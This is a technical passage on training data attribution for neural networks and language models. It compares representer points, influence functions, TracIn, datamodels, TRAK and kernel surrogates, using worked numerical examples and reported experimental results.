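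The self-explanation axiom resembles an axiom of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Under that axiom, a player who never adds anything gets nothing. The cycle axiom is harder to justify, because somebody who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "deer" has no obvious reason to care about products of scores around loops of training examples. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar present it as a generalisation of symmetry and compare it to a conservation law. They acknowledge that continuity and irreducibility are mainly there to make K a proper kernel, and the cycle axiom seems to have much the same purpose.

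A bigger limitation is that only the efficiency axiom involves f. Random positive weights on the training examples, combined with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels as the similarity, would satisfy all the other axioms without using the network.

Nor do those other axioms distinguish an example's share of a prediction from the effect of removing it. Consider linear regression with half the squared error summed over the examples and a fixed penalty (c/2)‖w‖². Removing example i lowers the output at x by exactly

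[rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)] · xᵢᵀA⁻¹x,

where A is Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ + cI, rᵢ is the label minus the output, and hᵢ is xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ. This is a fixed weight times a kernel, so true leave-one-out effects have the same form as representer values here. They generally do not add up to the prediction.

Fixing αᵢ means that, for a given kernel, a training example must contribute equally to any two test inputs that are equally similar to it. Training need not work that way. In the earlier example of Domingos's path kernel, one training example had the same total similarity to inputs A and B but contributed 2 to A's output and only 0.2 to B's, which no single weight can produce with that kernel. A different kernel could make the example more similar to A, but because the kernel is symmetric, this would also raise what A would contribute to the example's output if A were in the training set.

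### When the sum cannot match the network

Efficiency requires f to be a weighted sum of the functions K(xᵢ, ·). For the last-layer kernel, the weights w must therefore be a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). For an input with features (0, 1), the network outputs 1, but the input's similarity to the training example is zero, so every weighted sum gives 0. When there are many more examples than features, the feature vectors usually span the whole space, so an exact sum exists for any last layer, though its weights are not unique.

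If there is no exact sum, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar replace f with a surrogate g from the kernel's function space that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖g‖².

By the representer theorem, g is a weighted sum of kernels, so the contributions add up exactly to g and approximately to f. With the last-layer kernel, this is Yeh and colleagues' procedure for networks that are already trained. It is a regularised fit that compares g with f only at the training inputs, although Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar call it a projection. With a small λ, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels could match the network closely on the training images and still disagree with it on new ones.

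### Three ways to get the weights

After choosing a kernel, one still needs the weights. The surrogate's own loss supplies them:

αᵢ = −(1/(λn)) ∂L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))/∂g(xᵢ).

This surrogate derivative is the representer formula for a penalty with a factor of ½.

The target derivative avoids fitting a surrogate by using the network's loss on the training labels:

αᵢ = −∂L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)/∂f(xᵢ).

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar justify the substitution by noting that the surrogate's outputs are close to the network's, and the network's are close to the labels. But the surrogate derivative depends on the gap between surrogate and network, while the target derivative depends on the gap between network and label. These gaps can have opposite signs even when both are small. For example, with squared error, a label of 3, a network output of 2.9 and a surrogate output of 2.95, the two derivatives have opposite signs.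 The substitution is exact, apart from the factor 1/(λn), if the network's last layer was at a stationary point of the penalised loss and the kernel is the last-layer kernel.

The last option adds up derivatives during training. If stochastic gradient descent fits the surrogate without a penalty, each step that uses example i changes the output at x by a multiple of K(xᵢ, x). The total multiple is

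αᵢ = −Σₜ (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) ∂L(gₜ₋₁(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))/∂gₜ₋₁(xᵢ),

where the sum covers the steps whose batch Bₜ contains the example, ηₜ is the learning rate, and gₜ₋₁ is the surrogate just before the step. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar call the results tracking representers. In their experiments they save time by using the network's outputs and the labels from its original training run, so they only need to record one number whenever the network trains on an example.

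The choice of method can greatly change an example's weight, even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the model's output is w·x, the loss is half the squared error, and the only training example has feature 1 and label 2. Training starts at w = 0 and stops at w = 1.9. With λ = 0.1, the surrogate derivative gives the example a weight of 1.73, the target derivative gives 0.1, and tracking gives 1.9. The example's contribution to the output at x = 1 equals its weight, so tracking recovers the output of 1.9 exactly, the surrogate derivative comes close, and the target derivative is useful at most for ranking examples.

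Tracking is exact here because the kernel never changes. In a deep network the kernel does change, and combining accumulated weights with the final kernel can give badly wrong results. The training example that contributed 2 to A and 0.2 to B has an accumulated weight of 1.1. At the end of training, its similarity is 0 to A and 2 to B, so tracking would assign it contributions of 0 and 2.2. This example is deliberately extreme, but tracking did better than the other two kinds of weight when Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar removed training examples and retrained small image classifiers.

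### Sorting the methods

The table applies this classification to the methods described so far. For influence functions and TracIn, it uses the versions that explain an output instead of a loss.

| Method | Similarity | Weight | Is each score a fixed weight times a kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Last-layer features | Surrogate derivative | Yes |
| DualDA | Last-layer features | Weights of the support vector machine | Yes |
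| Engel and colleagues' surrogate | Normalised tangent kernel | Fitted to the labels | Yes, apart from an equal share of the offset |
| Influence functions | ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(x) | Target derivative | Yes, if H has only positive eigenvalues |
| Local Jacobian expansion | As for influence functions, last layer only | Target derivative | Approximately, without the equal share |
| TracIn | Tangent kernel at each checkpoint | Learning rate times target derivative at each checkpoint | No, one product per checkpoint |
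| Domingos's path kernel | Tangent kernel added up over training | Average derivative, which varies with the test input | No |

Influence functions have this form but don't satisfy efficiency, which requires the scores for a test input to sum to the model's output. At an exact minimum of an unpenalised loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so the influence scores for any test input also sum to zero.

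The condition on H matters because the Hessian of a real network can have negative eigenvalues, in which case an input can have a negative similarity to itself. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, show that a damping term must exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue to prevent this. The Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian using only first derivatives of the network, avoids the problem for convex losses.

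Wei and colleagues reach a similar classification by a different route. They ask how a finished model would change if it were trained a little further with and without a given example. A first-order approximation gives a dot product of gradients, which is TracIn with only the last checkpoint. A second-order approximation gives influence functions, and several newer methods differ mainly in how they simplify the matrix between the two gradients. TRAK with a single model compresses the gradients by random projection, and EK-FAC treats each layer separately. DataInf uses gradients of the loss, so its weight is the same for every example. Methods with different formulas can still give almost the same scores. For example, the cosine similarity between DataInf's scores and plain gradient dot products was typically above 0.95.

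TracIn does not generally fit this form. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar describe it as an extension with several kernels and several sets of weights. The sum of these products reduces to one weight times one kernel if the examples' derivatives stay in the same proportions to one another throughout training, but they rarely do. TracIn can even violate self-explanation. With squared error, suppose the output on a training example is 1 below its label at one checkpoint and 1 above it at the next, and the example's similarity to itself is 1 both times. With equal learning rates, its self-score is zero, but the example still has a nonzero score for any test input it resembles only at the first checkpoint.

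The original version of TracIn, which explains the test loss, does fit the form if the similarity can depend on labels. Each example gets one long vector, built by multiplying its loss gradient at each checkpoint by the square root of the learning rate and joining the results. The TracIn score is the dot product of the training example's vector and the test example's vector, with a weight of 1 for every training example. Moving the loss derivative from the weight into the similarity changes what the scores explain. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* points out that an excitatory example for the predicted class reduces the loss if the prediction is right but increases it if the prediction is wrong.

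Language model researchers still classify methods by how they compare gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) distinguishes raw gradients, gradients scaled to unit length, gradients adjusted as in the Adam optimiser, and gradients multiplied by an inverse Hessian.

### Penalties other than L2

The sums that Tsai, Yu and colleagues derive for the L1 and nuclear norm penalties are special cases of a more general method. For a linear model with penalty λr(w), setting the gradient to zero gives

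g = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ = −(1/(λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂(w·xᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and g is the gradient of r at w, or a suitable slope if r has a kink there. The next step is to find a matrix T, with no negative eigenvalues, that turns g back into w. Multiplying both sides by T gives w = Σᵢ αᵢTxᵢ, so the output at x is Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢᵀTx. The formula for the weights stays the same, and T defines the new similarity. For r = ½‖w‖², T leaves every vector unchanged. For the L1 penalty, T multiplies feature j by |wⱼ|.

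For example, suppose a linear model is fit to a single training example with features (2, 1) and label 3, using half the squared error and an L1 penalty with λ = 1. The solution is w = (1.25, 0), and α is 0.5. The new similarity to a test input x is 2.5x₁, so the example's contribution is 1.25x₁, which equals the model's prediction. With an ordinary dot product as the similarity, the contribution would be x₁ + 0.5x₂, which includes x₂ even though x₂ has zero weight in the model.

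The similarity now depends on the fitted model, and T is not unique. For L1, the matrix wwᵀ/Σⱼ|wⱼ| also turns g into w. The similarity between two inputs is then proportional to the product of their outputs, so any given training example supplies the same percentage of every prediction. This decomposition is exact but useless, which shows that an exact sum is not enough to justify the choice of similarity.

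The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, has two natural choices of T. In a recommender system, the matrix contains predicted ratings, with one row per user and one column per film. One choice splits a predicted rating into contributions from other users' ratings of the same film, and the other into contributions from the same user's ratings of other films. If the user has not yet rated the film, each explanation accounts for the whole prediction, but the two share no training ratings. Tsai, Yu and colleagues merge them into a single ranked list, whose contributions add to twice the prediction.

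Tsai, Yu and colleagues also apply the formula to matrix factorisation and two-tower networks without this penalty. Matrix factorisation learns a vector for each user and each film and predicts ratings from their dot products. Two-tower networks compute the two vectors with separate neural networks. The researchers treat these networks as fixed feature extractors. They assume that both kinds of model are implicitly regularised and drop the factor 1/(λn). The contributions then need not add up to the prediction. At an exact minimum of the unpenalised loss, the contributions from a user's own ratings would sum to zero, because the gradient with respect to that user's vector is zero.

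The rankings can still make sense. For a user with 87 ratings, a matrix factorisation model predicted a rating of 3.89 for *Star Trek VI*. Three of the six most important ratings were for other *Star Trek* films, although the model was not given titles or genres. The user's 5s for *Independence Day* and *Star Trek IV* raised the prediction, while a 3 for *Men in Black* and a 2 for *Star Trek V* lowered it. A high rating can also lower a prediction. Another user's 5 for the drama *Soul Food* lowered the predicted rating for *Star Wars*, probably because the model had learned a negative similarity between the two films.

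## Surrogates fitted to the results of retraining

The methods covered so far use a finished network or the record of one training run. A more direct way to find the effect of removing a training example is to train many networks on different subsets of the data and compare their outputs.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted a surrogate to the results of retraining networks on different subsets of the training data. The surrogate takes a list of the training examples used and predicts how a network trained on them would respond to one chosen test image. It therefore stands in for the whole training procedure. It does not use the content of the images, and each test image needs its own surrogate.

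### Datamodels

Let sᵢ be 1 if training example i is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and let f(s) be the output for the test image after training on that subset. A linear datamodel approximates this output by

f(s) ≈ β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢsᵢ,

and the coefficient βᵢ is the attribution of example i. Ilyas and colleagues estimate the coefficients in three steps:

1. Draw many random subsets that each contain the same fraction of the training set, such as half.
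2. Train a new network on each subset and record its margin on the test image, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.
3. Fit the coefficients to the margins by least squares with an L1 penalty, and choose the strength of the penalty using networks held out from the fit.

They use the margin because recording only whether the network was right would discard its confidence, and least squares is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes. The penalty reflects an expectation that each prediction depends on relatively few training examples. Without it, surrogates fitted to 300,000 networks had a larger prediction error than those fitted to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

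In a kernel machine, each training example's contribution is a fixed weight times a similarity. Datamodel coefficients don't have to take this form, but they require a separate fit for every test image, with 50,000 coefficients per fit for CIFAR-10.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on a collection of satellite images, each on a subset of half the data. Including the other subset sizes they tried, they trained almost four million networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were small and took 17 seconds each to train, so a machine with eight A100 graphics processors could train 300,000 of them in about a week. The same networks are used for every test image.

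On new random subsets of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99, with the actual margins averaged over 100 networks per subset. This figure pools all the test images, and some are much easier than others, so a surrogate that ignored the subset and always predicted an image's average margin might also have a high correlation. But Ilyas and colleagues also show that the predictions track the actual margins across subsets for each of three randomly chosen images.

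The datamodels were fitted only to random subsets, so removing chosen images from the full training set is a harder test. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, picked in several ways, and compared the predicted and actual changes in margin. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. They also used the coefficients to look for small groups of training images that a correct prediction depends on. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing at most 250 of the 50,000 training images caused a misclassification, and for a fifth of the 300, removing fewer than 40 did. With the best alternative method, it took more than 600 removals to cause misclassification for a fifth of the test images. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300 images.

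### What a coefficient measures

Suppose each training example enters the subset independently with probability p, and the regression has no penalty. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that the best coefficient βᵢ is then the average change in the output from adding example i to a random subset of the other examples. This is a leave-one-out effect averaged over many training sets, nearly all smaller than the full one.

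This changes the treatment of duplicates. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two identical training images is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Removing one image from the full training set has no effect. But if p = 0.5, the other copy is missing half the time, so each image has a coefficient of 0.5. The datamodel correctly predicts that removing both images lowers the output by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 0.5. If p = 0.75, each coefficient is only 0.25, so the datamodel also underestimates the effect of removing both. What the attribution measures therefore depends on the subset size. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted at different sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

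Saunshi and colleagues proved that the error of the best linear fit comes entirely from interactions, which are the effects of combinations of examples beyond the sum of their separate effects. They also found a way to estimate this error without fitting a datamodel. Of 1,000 test images, almost half had an estimated error below a tenth of the output's mean square. The fit was worst for images near the decision boundary, where the networks were neither confidently right nor confidently wrong and where predictions often most need explaining.

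Interactions between training examples can make the linear prediction badly wrong. Suppose a network recognises a rare animal only if at least three of five related photographs are in its training set, and each photograph is included with probability p = 0.9. Adding one photograph matters only if exactly two of the other four are present, which has a probability of about 0.05. The five coefficients therefore sum to about 0.24, so the linear model predicts a drop of that size when all five photographs are removed, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0. Saunshi and colleagues show that in examples like this the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group. They suggest that using margins helps because a margin keeps growing after the probability has levelled off near 1. If the probability is a sigmoid function of the number of related photographs, its logit is exactly linear in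 that number, and the effects of removing photographs add up. Whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

### The linear datamodeling score

The same experiment can test other attribution methods. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines the linear datamodeling score for this purpose. For each of several random training subsets of equal size, the sum of its examples' attribution scores is the predicted output, and a model trained on the subset gives the true output. The score for a test example is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true outputs across subsets, and a method's score is the average over test examples.

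Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores A = 2, B = 1, C = 0.5 and D = −1, and retraining on five subsets gives the outputs in the table.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 1 | 4.0 | 2 |
| A, C | 2.5 | 2 | 4.4 | 1 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| A, D | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 |
| C, D | −0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 |

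Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4. With m subsets, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus six times this sum divided by m(m² − 1), which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Multiplying every attribution by ten would not change the linear datamodeling score. Adding the same number to each would not change it either, because all the subsets are the same size. The equal share that the local Jacobian expansion gives to every example therefore has no effect on its score. The score also does not measure whether the attributions sum to the network's output.

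Randomness in training limits the achievable score, since even perfect attributions cannot predict random differences between runs. To reduce this noise, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 subsets and averaged their outputs.

### TRAK: simulating removals with gradients

Fitting datamodels is close to optimising this score directly, but it takes thousands of networks. Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, needs far fewer because it estimates the effects of removals from gradients:

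1. For an example whose correct class has probability p, take log(p/(1 − p)) as the output f. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, however many classes there are.
2. Approximate f as a linear function of the parameters around their trained values. Training the network then looks like fitting a logistic regression whose input for each example is the gradient of f.
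3. Shorten each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by random projection, as Engel and colleagues do. Write uᵢ for the shortened gradient of training example i and u for that of the test example.
4. Estimate the effect of each example on the test output with a formula for logistic regression, which takes a single step of Newton's method towards the solution without that example. Park and colleagues drop two factors that made little difference in practice, which leaves

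   uᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹uᵢ · (1 − pᵢ),

   where U has one row for each training example.
5. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a different random subset. Average the similarities and the factors 1 − pᵢ separately, then multiply the averages.
6. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

Suppose three training examples have shortened gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the network gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. If the test example's gradient is (1, 0), the similarities are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3, and the scores are about 0.07, −0.03 and 0.10. The second example has a negative score even though its dot product with the test example is zero, for the same reason as in the two-feature regression described earlier.

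Park and colleagues average the weight and the kernel separately, so each score is still one weight times one kernel until the last step. The averaging reduces the effect of chance in training. Using different subsets also helps with duplicates, since a network trained without one copy can reveal the effect of the other.

The next table compares TRAK with datamodels on two image datasets and on BERT fine-tuned for QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The times are for one A100 GPU.

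| Data | TRAK: networks | TRAK: minutes | TRAK: score | Datamodels: networks | Datamodels: minutes | Datamodels: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK if they are fitted to the results of even more networks. TracIn and influence functions scored between 0.008 and 0.114 on the same three tasks. Using several checkpoints from each training run can also save training time. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs, compared with 0.355 with 100 separately trained networks.

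These scores are good only relative to other methods, since a rank correlation of 0.27 leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained. Park and colleagues also choose the amount of shrinkage in the last step to maximise the linear datamodeling score, which gives TRAK some advantage on that measure. Methods that predict about equally well can still disagree about individual examples. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between TRAK's scores and the nonzero datamodel coefficients was only 0.26, even with 100 networks.

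TRAK can nevertheless find groups of training examples whose removal changes a model's output. Park and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. The cosine similarity between the model's representations of the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair in the model's representations lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the examples with the highest TracIn scores had no significant effect.

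### Kernels that compare training sets

TRAK and linear datamodels both assume that the effects of examples add up. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) drop this assumption in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. They mostly attribute performance to training tasks instead of single examples, but the mathematics is the same.

Their surrogate measures how similar two training sets are with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖s − s′‖²). Because s and s′ contain only zeros and ones, the squared distance is the number of tasks that are in one set but not the other. By the representer theorem, the fitted surrogate is

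g(s) = Σⱼ cⱼ K(sⱼ, s).

This is a kernel machine, but the sum runs over the subsets used to fit it. The surrogate predicts the result for a new subset by combining the results for similar subsets, so it can represent tasks that help only in combination.

Zhang and colleagues first show when a linear surrogate is enough. If F(s) is performance after training on subset s, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives at the full training set, the linear coefficients are approximately

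∇F + (p − 1)H𝟏 + ((1 − 2p)/2) diag(H),

where 𝟏 is a list of ones and diag(H) is the diagonal of H. The first term is the influence function, and the others reflect interactions and curvature. For the two duplicate images above, the influence is zero and the second term is 1 − p for each image, which gives the coefficients of 0.5 and 0.25 calculated earlier.

If H is small, influence functions and linear coefficients should agree. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a simple two-class problem in which performance was close to linear. True leave-one-out effects correlated at 0.98 with the linear coefficients and 0.97 with influence functions, and the two estimates correlated at 0.96 with each other.

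Interactions mattered more in other experiments. The kernel surrogate reduced the prediction error from 4.4 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and from 4.6 to 1.5 for a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, where the linear surrogate already worked well, the error fell only from 0.2 to 0.1. The linear datamodeling score improved less, from 0.18 to 0.30 on modular addition, from 0.44 to 0.52 on a quadratic version, and from 0.76 to 0.80 on the robot tasks.

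To avoid retraining for every subset, Zhang and colleagues linearise the network around its initial parameters and fit a regression on projected gradients, much as in TRAK. The average relative error of the linearisation was between 0.4% and 2.4% in their tests. With this shortcut, they fit the surrogate to simulated retraining, so any error in the simulation carries over to the surrogate.

A kernel surrogate has no coefficient for each task, so Zhang and colleagues score a task by the surrogate's average prediction over random subsets that include it. This averages out the interactions that the kernel captured. If tasks enter the subsets independently and with equal probability, the scores rank tasks in the same order, apart from sampling error, as the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the kernel surrogate's predictions. The kernel may still improve the ranking by making those predictions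 more accurate.

### Scores that depend on the other examples

An alternative is to keep the interactions and let the score depend on the rest of the training set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution*, do this for examples with several modalities, such as a stretch of road with a satellite image and a table of traffic data. A selection S records which modalities of which examples are in the training set. If ĝ(S) is the surrogate's prediction of the test loss, the score of a modality is

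ĝ(S without it) − ĝ(S with it),

with everything else in S held fixed. A positive score means that including the modality lowers the loss.

For example, suppose the test loss is 1.0 when the model is trained without the image or the table, 0.9 with either one alone, and 0.3 with both. Adding the table lowers the loss by 0.1 if the image is absent and by 0.6 if it is present. A linear surrogate fitted to all four cases would give the table a score of 0.35, which is wrong in both situations. The same problem arises with whole examples that are duplicates. Adding one has no effect if the other is already present but has the pair's full effect if it is absent, so no single score can be right for every training set.

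The kernel in this work measures the similarity of two selections as the product of two terms. The first is multiplied by exp(−γ₁) for each example that is in one selection but entirely absent from the other. The second is multiplied by exp(−γ₂) for each modality that differs within examples present in both. The surrogate can therefore treat the loss of a whole example differently from the loss of its image. For two modalities, Zhang and colleagues prove that the product is a valid kernel if γ₁ is large enough relative to γ₂.

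Zhang and colleagues tested the surrogate on predicting traffic accidents in six US states. Its linear datamodeling scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.24 to 0.58 for linear surrogates and 0.12 to 0.26 for TRAK. Most of the improvement seems to come from using a kernel, with or without the two-part structure. In the three states where they also tried a kernel without that structure, adding it raised the score by only 9.6%, while the full method scored about 35% higher than linear surrogates on average. When they kept only the 20% of satellite images with the highest scores, accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points higher than with the best competing method in each state. The images they kept tended to show roads, and the rest mostly showed vegetation.

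### A training recipe or a particular network

Ilyas and colleagues emphasise that datamodels describe a class of models rather than a specific one, because the regression averages over chance differences between training runs. Suppose removing an example raises the output by 1 with one random starting point and lowers it by 1 with another. The average effect is zero, although the removal changes the output of both networks. If one network misclassifies an image that most networks trained the same way classify correctly, a datamodel explains the correct classification rather than that network's mistake. Representer points at least decompose the output of the individual network, or of a surrogate fitted to it.

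Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of any such prediction into the squared gap between the prediction and the average output over training runs, which a better method can reduce, and the variance between runs, which no attribution to data can explain. They remove this variance by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the output depends only on which examples are included. They then differentiate backwards through every training step to compute exactly how the final output responds to small changes in each example's weight.

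For a small network on CIFAR-10, this gave a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 when a random 1% of the training data was dropped, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. The score fell as more data was dropped, because the estimate is still linear. Explaining each prediction takes three to five times as long as training the network. Small changes in the weights must also have smooth effects on the result, which may require altering the training procedure.

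Long training runs can also be a problem. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports scores of only 0.17 to 0.22 for a full run of an 86-million-parameter model, even after clipping the calculation to prevent overflow. Scores were between 0.86 and 0.99 for 100-step stretches starting from saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, but these apply only to the data used within each stretch, because the checkpoint already reflects everything the model learned earlier.

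## Language models

Datamodels require thousands of training runs, and a large language model is too expensive to train more than a few times. Last-layer surrogates avoid retraining, but they become very large for language models, because the model makes many predictions per text and each prediction has tens of thousands of possible tokens.

### One prediction per token

A typical language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its last layer multiplies the final hidden state h, a list of features, by a matrix W with one row for each vocabulary token. Each position in a text is therefore a separate classification problem, and a document of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 training examples.

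The representer formula still works in principle. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, write the gradient of the loss at position t with respect to W as rₜhₜᵀ. Here rₜ lists the model's probability for every token, minus 1 for the token that actually came next. At a stationary point with an L2 penalty, the logit for token v at a test position with hidden state h is then

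Σₜ αₜ(v) hₜ·h, with αₜ(v) = −rₜ(v)/(2λn),

where the sum runs over all n positions in the training text. In the logit for "Paris", each position where "Paris" came next has a positive weight, and every other position has a negative one, usually tiny. A document's contribution is the total for its positions.

Pretraining usually stops well before the gradient reaches zero, so one would have to refit the last layer before applying the formula. Many models also use the same matrix W for the last layer and for the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the first layer. The gradient with respect to W then has a second part, from the embeddings, which the formula leaves out.

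The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. With 4,096 features at two bytes each, the hidden states for a trillion training tokens take up about 8 petabytes. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the weights take up another 100 petabytes, although most of them are negligible. Ran and colleagues found that the 128 highest-scoring tokens, together with the correct one, account for 99.6% of the squared length of rₜ. Gradients of the whole network are larger still. Ran and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradients for only 10,000 training examples take up roughly 140 terabytes. Most researchers therefore attribute a model's behaviour to its fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than the pretraining corpus.

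### First layer or last

Even with fine-tuning data, researchers often save computation by using only the last layer's gradients. Yeh (who had also proposed representer points), Taly and colleagues (2022) argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that this is a poor choice. They compared three last-layer methods with a version of TracIn that uses only the word embeddings' gradients.

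In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small BERT on 50,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones and chose 40 test comments. For each test comment and each method, they removed between 10 and 100 of the most helpful training comments, retrained ten times, and recorded the average change in the output for the correct class. They did the same with the most harmful comments. The table shows the change after removing helpful comments, which should be negative, followed by the change after removing harmful ones, which should be positive. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

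| Task and network | TracIn, word embeddings | TracIn, last layer | Representer points | Influence functions, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.008 / 0.021 | −0.008 / 0.014 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.166 / 0.130 | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.016 / 0.028 | −0.018 / 0.033 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | −0.030 / 0.033 | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.004 / 0.012 | −0.011 / 0.023 |

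The embeddings do better in every row, though by much less on RoBERTa. Yeh and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation. Many examples share the general features in the last layer, so nearly every training example changes the same weights, some in one direction and some in the other. If one example moves a weight by 3 and another moves it by −2.9, the weight barely changes, but both examples get large scores. Yeh and colleagues measure cancellation by adding up the sizes of the changes that all the examples make to a set of weights, then dividing by the size of the net change. For the two examples above, the ratio is 5.9/0.1 = 59.

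On a small convolutional network that classifies news stories, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Biases, which every example affects, had a ratio of 16,789. They made up only 102 of the more than 21,000 parameters outside the embeddings, but leaving them out of TracIn nearly doubled the effect of removing helpful examples, from −0.036 to −0.065.

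Large terms of opposite sign can still add up to the right logit, so cancellation does not make a decomposition wrong. It becomes a problem when someone expects that removing the examples with the largest terms will change the prediction. TracIn on the embeddings is meant to find examples whose removal changes the prediction, and its scores do not add up to the model's output.

### What the embedding gradients contain

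A token's embedding has a nonzero gradient only if the token occurs in the text, so two texts can get a nonzero score only through tokens they share. The gradient also depends on the token's context, because it passes back through every layer. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs containing "not" on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The similarity for "not" was 0.34 when two examples used it as a negation and had the same label, and −0.12 when the labels were opposite. It was only −0.05 when one of the examples used "not" in the phrase "not only".

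The score also splits into one part per word. A training comment labelled non-toxic had a score of −9.2 for one toxic test comment, and the word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of that. For another toxic comment, most of the score came from the word "end".

Yeh and colleagues kept the loss terms of last-layer TracIn but replaced its similarity with a simple measure of word overlap. On toxic comments this gave −0.067 and 0.063, worse than the embeddings but much better than any last-layer method. Since only the similarity differed, the last layer's weakness on toxic comments probably comes from h·h′ rather than from the loss terms. Word overlap had almost no effect when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where a single negation can reverse the answer. A shortened version of the embedding method reached −0.198 and 0.169 on that task, compared with 0.006 and 0.026 for last-layer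 TracIn.

Texts with no important words in common are harder to compare, but the embedding method can still compare them through punctuation and the special tokens that mark the start and end of every text. When Yeh and colleagues restricted the search to the 5,000 training comments with the least overlap, the embedding method did better than the last-layer methods, but only if they kept the embeddings fixed during training. If they let the embeddings change, removing the examples chosen by any of the methods made no difference to the prediction.

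### Later evidence on the choice of layer

All of these networks were classifiers, and Yeh and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for models that generate text. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, question the result even for classifiers. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on language tasks where some of the training labels were wrong. They then scored the training examples using one group of layers at a time, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, and retrained.

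The embeddings again had the least cancellation, but across layers the cancellation ratio was at most weakly correlated with accuracy after retraining. Early and middle attention layers often worked best in the larger models. The last layer did poorly when Vitel and Chhabra averaged its scores over many validation examples. When they instead used each validation example to vote for the training examples it ranked lowest, TracIn on the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from twelfth place to joint first. The last layer therefore contained useful information about which examples were harmful, but a few very large scores had probably dominated the average. Voting helps with cleaning a dataset, but it cannot improve the explanation of a single prediction, because there is only one example to vote. On Llama 3.2 1B, no combination of layer and method beat removing examples at random.

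For models that generate text, the mathematics gives some reason to expect less cancellation. The product of two positions' last-layer gradients is

(rₛ·rₜ)(hₛ·hₜ).

With 50,000 possible tokens, the errors rₛ and rₜ have a product near zero when they involve different tokens, so the two positions hardly affect each other through W. This differs from a two-class model, where the errors always point in the same or opposite directions and every example therefore counts for or against every other.

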